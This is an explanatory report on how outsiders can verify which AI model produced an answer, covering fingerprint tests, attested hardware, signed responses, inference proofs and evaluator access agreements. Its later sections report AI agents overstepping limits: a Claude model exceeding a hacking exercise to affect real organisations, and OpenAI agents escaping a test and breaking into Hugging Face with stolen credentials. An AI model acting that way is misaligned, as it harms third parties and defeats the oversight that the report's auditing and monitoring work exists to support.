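Several newer tests look for model behavior that is hard to hide. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model may give the same wrong height for a little-known mountain every time, while other models give different figures. The auditor collects such answers from the official service, measures how often they change when the questions are repeated, and checks whether a reseller's answers differ from the official ones more often than that.

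Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier as the claimed model or cheaper, and it raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. It missed some swaps to a model in a more expensive tier, but a provider has little reason to make those. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions. KBF could catch partial swaps 95% of the time only if the provider swapped a large enough share of requests. Depending on the pair of models, that share was 15% to 34% for budget substitutes and 22% to 55% for substitutes of a similar class.

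Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test, IRIS, prompts a model for random numbers, because each model produces some numbers more often than others in its own pattern. In one comparison of commercial models, it typically needed about 8 requests to detect a 40% swap and 64 to detect a 5% swap. A stricter version with 80 requests caught 30% swaps 85% of the time, but that rate covers only the 218 pairs of models that were distinct enough to test and excludes another 54 pairs.

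These two tests partly differ in what counts as the same model. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open-weight model. Its designers attribute this to differences in compression and software. KBF is designed to ignore differences in how a company deploys a model, and its stability checks included quantization, so it is probably the wrong tool for catching a compressed copy.

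Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with honest variation directly. Their test needs the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open models. The auditor collects 200 answers and uses a local copy of the model to calculate how surprising each one is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is high when the model gave a low probability to words in the answer. An honest company's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises the alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight in the main tests.

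When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary hosts. But when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform with longer answers, the test detected at most 7% of substitutions, even with a quarter of requests replaced.

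*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested model swaps that begin partway through a conversation. After eight turns, its method detected about 35% of swaps when the substitute wrote a quarter of the later answers, and 78% when the substitute wrote half.

### What a failed test means

Researchers have mostly used these tests on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight models at each of three unofficial resellers, and 11 of the 24 failed. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 models on six platforms. They also found seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

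An enclave relay such as AEGIS would stop a reseller from making these swaps unnoticed. The tests are less useful against the provider itself, because the reference answers for a closed model come from the provider's official service. An auditor who suspects OpenAI, for example, can only compare its current service with its past service.

A failed test doesn't prove a swap either, since a hidden instruction can have much the same effect. In a pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse any it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. Some resellers may be adding instructions of their own. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens and two resellers counted 4,416. Either a long hidden prompt or false accounting would explain the difference.

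Passing a fingerprint test also doesn't guarantee the usual quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined, yet scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven gained or lost a flag. One reseller that had passed earlier now sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would be consistent with the reseller sending some requests to an older model.

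*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) calls a fingerprint a probabilistic claim, better suited to detecting unintended changes than to proving a model's identity against a motivated provider. Publishing the test questions lets others repeat the check but also lets the provider prepare for it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

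Relays and statistical tests can support each other. If a company accused of a swap claimed that the auditor invented the bad answers, the auditor could rebut this with the relay's receipts. But the tests work on batches of answers, so if 10% of a provider's answers come from a cheaper model, a reader with one disputed transcript still can't tell whether the cheaper model wrote it.

### Running an open model in attested hardware

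Open-weight models avoid this problem. Anyone with the hardware can download the weights and serve the model from an enclave, without the developer installing anything or signing the answers. The attestation then covers the computation itself instead of just the connection to someone else's server. This doesn't help with GPT-6 or Claude, because their developers keep the weights secret.

A large model needs graphics chips as well as an ordinary processor, so both have to be protected. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a prototype that uses Nvidia's H100 in its confidential mode:

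1. The user's computer and the processor's enclave agree on a fresh encryption key.
2. The processor and the graphics chip each supply a hardware attestation. The user's computer checks both, and compares the measurement of the virtual machine with a published value.
3. The user's computer sends the encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model on the graphics chip over an encrypted link, and encrypts and signs the answer.

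The checks took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, protection slowed larger models less. Averaged over different loads, it reduced queries per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Larger models spend more of their time on calculation, which runs at normal speed, and less on moving encrypted data between chips. Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss for an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 requests at once.

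The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used closed-source code to run the virtual machine. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration therefore required trusting Azure, although a host could avoid this by using software that outsiders can inspect.

### Following a prompt through Venice and Phala

Commercial services already sell this kind of protection, and an audit in 2026 shows how much can be missing from it. Venice, which sells access to many models, has an encrypted option that uses enclaves run by Phala. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined it while improving a program he had written to connect to it. A prompt makes three hops:

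1. The program on the user's computer encrypts the prompt with a key from an Intel TDX attestation. Venice passes on the encrypted text to a gateway in a Phala enclave, which decrypts it.
2. The gateway checks the attestation of a second machine, an inference router, and ties its TLS connection to the key in that attestation.
3. The router passes the prompt to a machine with the graphics chips that run the model.

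The user checks only the gateway directly and relies on its code to check the next machine. This can work if the user knows exactly what that code does. Bednar verified the chain as far as the second hop and found several gaps.

The most basic problem was that the gateway built its program at start-up, using a cache that survived restarts. The measurement therefore didn't identify a finished program, and if someone altered the cache, the gateway could run different code under the same measurement. The remedy is to build the program beforehand, publish it and measure the exact file that runs.

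Someone could also have changed the program after it started. The operator could supply an SSH key, which would let its holder log in remotely with full control, and the attestation didn't show whether anyone had done so.

The gateway also checked the next machine but only recorded the results, so a prompt on Venice's route could still go through after a failed check. The measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests.

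The last gap matters most for identifying the model, because the attestations didn't cover the model's weights or the software that served it. A Venice customer therefore had some evidence about who could read the prompt, but had to trust the companies about which model answered it. Even if every machine in the chain had been genuine, the last one could have loaded a smaller model.

Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not to keep logs. He reports that a separate review also found that attestation covered only parts of Venice's system. That review came from a project that checks about twenty such services daily.

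### Tying the measurement to a weights file

Closing that last gap takes a chain of hashes from the hardware to the weights. Cai and colleagues describe one way to build it:

1. The processor measures the operating system's kernel, its start-up command and a small set of files that it loads first.
2. A program among those files checks the rest of the disk, including the serving software, against an expected hash. In their demonstration, this hash is part of the measured start-up command.
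3. The serving software computes the hash of the weights file and checks it against the expected value for that model.
4. The user downloads the developer's published weights, computes the same hash and compares the two.

The serving software must refuse to run if the weights don't match. It should also put the hash of the weights in each receipt, as Tsyrulnikov's AIR format requires.

This solves the problem that the text classifiers could not. An FP8 copy of a model may write almost exactly like the original, but its file has a different hash. The host also can't swap models for 1% of requests, as long as the measured software can't load a second model or send requests elsewhere.

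Someone still has to read that software, because serving programs can compress weights while loading them. A host could pass the hash check and then run a compressed model, so the measurement has to cover the settings that control compression. The attestation also fails if the host can forge the hardware's evidence, as TEE.fail did.

Even if the weights' hash matches, the host could still add a hidden system prompt, change the temperature, cut answers short or return a stored answer. Mei and colleagues found that six of the 36 hosts they probed appeared to ignore the requested temperature. One host of Qwen3.8-27B openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

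The measured program can deal with this by fixing these settings in its code, or by recording every setting in the receipt, along with the full prompt the model received.

Rerunning the prompt can't replace these records, because the answer may differ even with random sampling turned off. If the model's weights are open, a third party can at least calculate how likely the model was to produce the disputed text. A very unlikely text would be suspicious, but a careful forger could write one that the model was likely to produce.

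Cai and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the same method for secret weights. Users couldn't match the hash to a file they had inspected, but they could see whether the hash changed. If a provider silently switched to a less capable model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, the hash in users' receipts would be different. But only the provider has the weights, so it would have to agree to run the system.

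## When the provider takes part: signed responses and proofs of inference

A provider could prove that a transcript came from it by signing its own receipts and publishing the matching public key on its website. Anyone could then check the transcript without a notary or an enclave. The relying party would have to trust the provider's account of what it sent, but no relay or notary is in a better position to give one.

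Signing also slows the service very little. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe sign-c, which signs the tool calls in a model's response. It added 0.0167% to the response time. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested signed billing receipts with five models, and the service kept 94% to 107% of its usual throughput.

A valid signature can confirm that a text is genuine, but a missing one would be suspicious only once people routinely attached signatures. The forged error message in the 2024 troll hoax would have had no valid signature, but neither would a genuine screenshot.

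### Why providers might not sign

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to sign their ordinary API answers in a way that outsiders can check. In May, Luo and colleagues wrote that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags to their responses. An example response in Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* has a "signature" field on the model's reasoning but not on the answer.

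Explanations for this are largely guesswork. One possible reason is commercial. A signed legal analysis could convince people who never paid the provider for it, so some of them might reuse it instead of sending their own request. This seems unlikely to be the whole reason, since most answers depend on one user's question and files, and people can already copy the text for free. A provider may also be wary of giving users lasting proof of its models' mistakes.

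Routers often reorder the fields in a response or change its spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. sign-c avoids this by signing a standard form of each tool call, together with the reason the model stopped. It doesn't sign the prose, so it would protect a coding agent from a rewritten command but wouldn't authenticate a published chat.

A dishonest router could also remove the signature. Under sign-c, the user's software already has a list of the services that sign, and it rejects any unsigned response from them. Luo and colleagues tested this by placing their own signing gateway in front of the models, so no provider had to take part.

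### A check that only the provider can perform

Providers already protect one part of a response, the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. A model may need this reasoning again on the next turn. If the provider doesn't store the conversation, the user's software has to keep the reasoning and send it back. OpenAI's *websocket events* describes an encrypted copy for this purpose. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that Claude's full reasoning is encrypted inside the "signature" field, which the API uses to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

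The field's name is misleading. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, reports tests that found no signature in the field. The contents looked like authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key to hide data and detect any change to it. Only someone with the provider's key can check for changes, and anyone with that key could also forge new blocks.

A stranger could check a disputed block by sending it to the provider's API and seeing whether it is accepted. This might work, because in the blog post's tests both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs accepted blocks from a different user's account. But acceptance would prove only that the provider had once created the block. The answer is outside the protected data, so a dishonest user could put a genuine block next to an invented answer. The post also urges providers to stop accepting blocks from other accounts, which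 would make this check impossible.

### How AEX signs a response

*AEX*, published in March 2026, describes a way to sign the whole response without changing the rest of the API. A client asks for a signature by adding a field called "attestation" to its request. The response then comes back as usual, with one extra field of the same name. For a simple answer, the field contains:

- the signer's web address and the identifier of its key
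- a hash of the request
- a hash of the answer, and whether the signer streamed it
- the client's nonce, if it sent one
- the signature

Both hashes use a canonical form of the data, with a fixed field order and number format, so harmless reformatting doesn't change them. The client can choose to cover the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. In the last case, the hash also records which of the named fields were absent, so if a client names "tools" but sends none, a router can't add a tool without changing the hash.

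A streamed answer needs more care, because someone could drop or reorder its pieces. Let r be the request hash, and let e be the hash of the request after any declared changes. If there were none, e = r. Leaving out some fixed labels, AEX computes

c₀ = SHA-256(r ‖ e)

cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA-256(i ‖ piece i))

Suppose an answer arrives in three pieces, "The contract is", "not" and "valid". The signature comes with the last piece and covers c₃. If a router removes "not", the client computes a different final value and rejects the answer. If the connection breaks before the last piece, the client has no final signature, so it knows the answer is incomplete. The provider can also sign some of the earlier values, so that the client can verify the beginning of a long answer before the rest arrives.

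The signature alone doesn't establish who signed. Under AEX, signers publish their public keys at a standard address on their websites, but a dishonest router can publish a key too. A reader who wants evidence from OpenAI must therefore check the signature against OpenAI's key. Someone who might need the evidence years later should also save the key, because providers occasionally replace their keys and AEX only calls for keeping old ones available for a limited period.

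### Receipts for changes along the way

Some intermediaries change text for good reasons. For example, a company's gateway might add a standing instruction to each employee's request and remove phone numbers from the answers. An ordinary signature over the employee's request and the provider's answer would then fail verification.

AEX handles this with a chain of receipts:

1. The gateway signs a statement that request hash A became request hash B under a named policy.
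2. The provider signs the hash of its original answer, C.
3. The gateway signs a statement that C became D, and then signs the final response, which includes all these receipts.

The employee's software checks that A matches the request it sent, that D matches the answer it received, and that the signed steps between them have no gaps. It doesn't need to see the original answer. Once a gateway has changed a stream, AEX no longer allows signatures on its early pieces, because the provider's signatures would refer to different text.

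These receipts identify who changed the text, but they don't show that the change was reasonable. A gateway could replace "no" with "yes", sign an accurate receipt for the replacement, and produce a chain that passes every check. Readers who want the provider's own words should reject any answer with an output receipt.

### What the signature leaves unproved

A valid AEX signature doesn't prove which weights, hardware or hidden prompt (if any) the provider used, whether a document search or policy system shaped the answer, or whether the answer is true. If intermediaries changed the answer, the client may never see the earlier versions. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the statement.

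Signatures don't prevent selective publication either. Unlike a relay, a provider sees every request from an account, so it could sign a statement of how many times the account had sent the same question. AEX doesn't include such a count, and a user could get around it with a second account.

Yongjie Guan, who designed AEX, has tested it only on one computer with a simulated provider. All 100 timed runs passed verification, which typically took about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple answer and 1.5 milliseconds for a stream that a gateway had changed. Companies would still need independent implementations that agree on every detail of the format.

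### Committing to a closed model

A signature is weak evidence of which model answered, because it comes from the provider accused of switching models. *FlashProve-Next*, from November 2026, instead has the provider prove how it computed an answer without revealing its weights. Its designer, Liang Song, wanted anyone with an ordinary computer to be able to check the proof.

The provider first publishes a short value, called the model_id, that commits it to the exact weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing each token without revealing them. A separate one-time proof shows that the commitment is properly formed.

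If an auditor tests the model behind a given model_id, later users can tell whether they are getting the same one, because switching to another model would require a different model_id or cause the proof to fail. The model_id doesn't guarantee that the model is good or that its marketing name is accurate. A provider could commit to a small model from the start.

For each answer, the process then works as follows:

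1. The provider runs the model normally. Added software records the numbers entering and leaving each large calculation, such as a matrix multiplication. Song calls this record the trace.
2. When the answer is finished, the provider commits to the trace, the request and the answer. It can no longer change any of them without starting again.
3. A hash of these commitments selects random parts of the calculation and random tokens to check. Expensive calculations are more likely to come up.
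4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected calculation follows from its recorded inputs and the committed weights. The proof allows for the small rounding errors that real hardware makes.
5. It also proves that each selected token follows from the committed rule.

The verifier needs only the model_id, the request, the answer and the proof, and never sees the weights, the hidden prompt or the trace. The client's nonce is part of what the provider proves, so an old proof won't work for a new request. The proof also establishes the answer's origin, because only someone with the weights could have made it.

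### How much can go wrong unnoticed

By default, FlashProve-Next is guaranteed to catch a provider only if at least half the calculation or half the tokens are wrong. Song states that a provider could skip just under half the work on every answer and still pass.

If half the tokens are wrong, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is (1/2)^k. Ten checks would already bring this below one in a thousand. But the provider computes the random selection itself, so it can keep changing some random input until it gets a lucky one. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2^-40. With 105 checks,

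2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41.

FlashProve-Next needs 315 checks, with 105 each for calculations on the input, calculations for the answer, and choices of tokens. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would raise the total to 2,073 checks, which is about 6.6 times as much work.

These thresholds make sense against a provider that wants to save money, since answering with a smaller model makes nearly every calculation wrong. They offer little protection against a provider that wants to change what an answer says. Suppose it runs the full model but forces one token in a 200-token answer, turning "safe" into "unsafe". The chance that 105 random checks include that token is 1 − (199/200)^105, or about 41%, and if they do, the provider could try again. Song lists this kind of tampering as outside the system's goals.

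The allowance for rounding could also let a provider skip some work on long documents. Song estimates that with 32,000 tokens of code, a provider that knew exactly which details the model would ignore could skip up to 37% of the work without exceeding the allowance. A real provider would have to guess, and would probably skip less.

### What a proof costs

Song has produced proofs for complete answers only with small models from the Qwen family:

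| Model | Checks | Total time | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MB | 7.2 s |

Part of the newer version's speedup in the table comes from running on a larger graphics card and making fewer checks. It needs fewer checks because the client supplies a random number after the provider has committed to the trace, which makes it much harder for the provider to retry. It also accepts a higher chance of error, about one in a million.

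The run with Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a larger model, but its six checks provide little security. Only two of them covered tokens, so a provider that replaced half the tokens would pass both a quarter of the time.

With Qwen3-0.6B, the newer version took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would still use about as much computing power as running the model. This could deter a provider from routinely cutting corners, but it wouldn't help a reader with one disputed transcript unless the provider had selected that answer for proving or kept its trace.

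In a smaller test with 12 checks, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 false ones, including ones for a heavily compressed model, skipped layers, a different hidden prompt and an edited reply. Song has also proved the sampling calculations in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean proofs use an abstract model that isn't yet connected to the actual proving software, so an error in the software could still let a false proof through.

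### Proving every step instead

A full zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation, so no amount of skipped work is small enough to pass. It would catch the single forced token if it also covered the choice of tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

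These systems also usually prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas providers run models with floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. On a long answer, the two versions can produce different tokens, in which case an honest provider can't prove the answer it sent. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking each selected calculation against the numbers the real model used.

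Anchuri and colleagues reduce the time needed much further, to milliseconds. In their method, the provider commits to a trace and reveals a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. This gives a weaker guarantee for any one answer, so it suits repeated audits where a provider would face a penalty if caught. In tests with Llama-2-7B, the obvious ways of faking a trace failed, though a determined provider might find a better way.

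### Cohere's attested service

Cohere, which develops its own language models, offers hardware evidence instead of proofs. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs each customer's deployment in enclaves that cover the processor and the graphics chips. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a proxy, a small program on the customer's side, checks the deployment before sending anything.

If the deployment uses AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it directly, using an Nvidia service for the graphics chips. If it uses Intel processors, Intel's own service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. In both cases, the proxy then checks the measurements against a published policy and ties its connection to the enclave, much as AEGIS's sidecar does.

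Cohere also publishes the software's source code, makes the builds reproducible, and releases the expected measurements with signatures in a public log. This gives customers more to inspect than Venice's customers had when Bednar examined that service. But the model's weights aren't on Cohere's list of measured components, which includes the firmware, kernel and serving software. A customer who wants evidence of the model's identity would need to check whether the measured software verifies a hash of the weights before loading them.

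Every response comes with an attestation certificate that covers the hardware, the software and the policy but doesn't include a signature on the answer. As with AEGIS, the customer gets good evidence but can't use it to prove the answer's origin to a third party. The evidence also depends on the physical security of the servers, since attacks such as DDRop work on both the AMD and Intel technologies that Cohere uses.

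### Ranking the methods

The methods below run roughly from the least work for the provider to the most.

| Method | Evidence of origin for a stranger | Evidence of model identity | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reasoning blocks | None for the answer | None | Nothing new |
| sign-c | Tool calls only | None | Sign each response and publish a key |
| AEX | The whole answer and its request | Only the provider's word | Sign each response, publish keys and support the format |
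| Cohere's attested service | None for the answer's text | Good, if the measured software checks the weights | Use protected hardware and publish reproducible software |
| FlashProve-Next | The whole answer | Strong against large substitutions | Record each calculation and spend about 100 times the cost of an answer on each proof |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The whole answer | Strongest, but usually for a whole-number version of the model | Prove every calculation |

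AEX offers by far the most benefit for the effort in disputes about what a model wrote. The more demanding methods are worthwhile mainly when the provider itself is under suspicion.

A provider could also combine AEX with the weight checks that Cai and colleagues proposed for enclaves, since AEX allows an enclave to be the signer. A third party could then verify both the text and which model produced it, if they trusted the hardware and whoever housed it. Protected hardware slows large models only slightly, so this would add far less overhead than proving even 1% of the answers.

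## Agreements that give outsiders access to provider systems

Even if a provider signed every answer, the answers would leave out much of what outsiders want to know about the company. For example, Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A signature on an answer from one of those chats would have proved that it came from Anthropic, but not that the filters were off. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed the gap in a report on its own risks.

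Outsiders who don't want to wait for such disclosures need an access agreement. This is a contract, voluntary arrangement or legal duty under which a provider lets them inspect or query its internal systems.

### Government testers and models without safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models by agreement with the providers. The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. According to the announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agreements provide for joint research and for access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement doesn't cover who may publish the results or how either side can leave. No law required the companies to sign, so they can presumably withdraw.

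The British institute's work shows more clearly what such access allows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations.

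An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test. A relay or notary connected to Fable 5, the general-release model, would have attested to outputs produced with the safeguards on. The institute could also publish unflattering results. It released its own report on August 4, and in October it published a second report alongside Anthropic's analysis.

### How METR's terms changed during 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked inside several providers under different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Any company could withdraw midway and redact non-public facts, but METR did not need their approval for the final report.

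METR's next reviews of Anthropic gave the company more control in one case and METR much more access in another.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do | What the company redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Material from four companies | Withdraw midway, redact non-public facts | Nothing important beyond what METR noted |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | The internal version of one risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
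| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

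The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Those categories seem narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that METR described three weeks later. METR had started that assessment in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. A company's latest announcement may not apply to a given evaluator's report, so anyone who relies on the report should check the terms that governed it.

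### What METR saw in Anthropic's August report

METR's October review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what even limited access can add. Anthropic published the report in August with some passages removed. It covers the period to July 15 and includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. One section considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

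Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned at all, and argues that if a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Those safeguards include software that reviews records of the models' work inside the company and restrictions that block some actions outright.

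*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed this argument using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. The reviewers didn't inspect the monitoring software or question its builders. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

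The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if the present risk is low, if future models become more capable, Anthropic will be less protected by the limits on their abilities and will depend more on the monitoring that METR had doubts about.

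No certified output could have revealed this. The examples concerned Anthropic's internal records, which never pass through a customer's connection.

The review also shared a weakness with receipts. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge only the examples that Anthropic had put in its internal report, so they could not have noticed if the company had left a serious failure out of both versions, deliberately or by accident.

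A provider can miss relevant records by accident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during security tests and broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

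Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so without METR's request. A company that knows an outsider will examine its records has a reason to check them first.

### A public estimate and a private one

METR's November assessment involved much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

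METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One estimate, which used Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

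Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still list which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

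Like the visible gaps in a TLSNotary transcript, that list shows readers that something was removed. But METR warned that some of its redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers know that important evidence is missing and have to take METR's word for what it supports.

On one point, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) lets readers compare the public version of the August risk report with the private version METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

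The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to 2. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access can expose simpler errors too. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) also combined non-public evidence with its own measurements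 of how long a software task the model could complete.

### Independent, but by permission

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that it is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors face stricter rules.

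Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR has less authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish a warning and rely on others to act on it.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its detailed terms. The lack of a veto and METR's willingness to publish criticism address part of his argument. Anthropic also wants evaluators not to hold its shares. But these terms don't give METR a right to continued access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public that its access had stopped, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't restore the access.

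A provider has less influence over a relay. It can block the relay's account, but it can't redact a receipt that someone has already saved or get the relay to soften the wording of an answer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on employees who will answer its questions. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

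The dispute partly concerns METR. In July, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details.

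Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had made staff afraid to disagree openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

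OpenAI rejects this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of the violations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

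The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee with a duty to talk to an evaluator can still break a legitimate rule in doing so, for instance by sending another customer's data. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine rule more strictly because the information was embarrassing.

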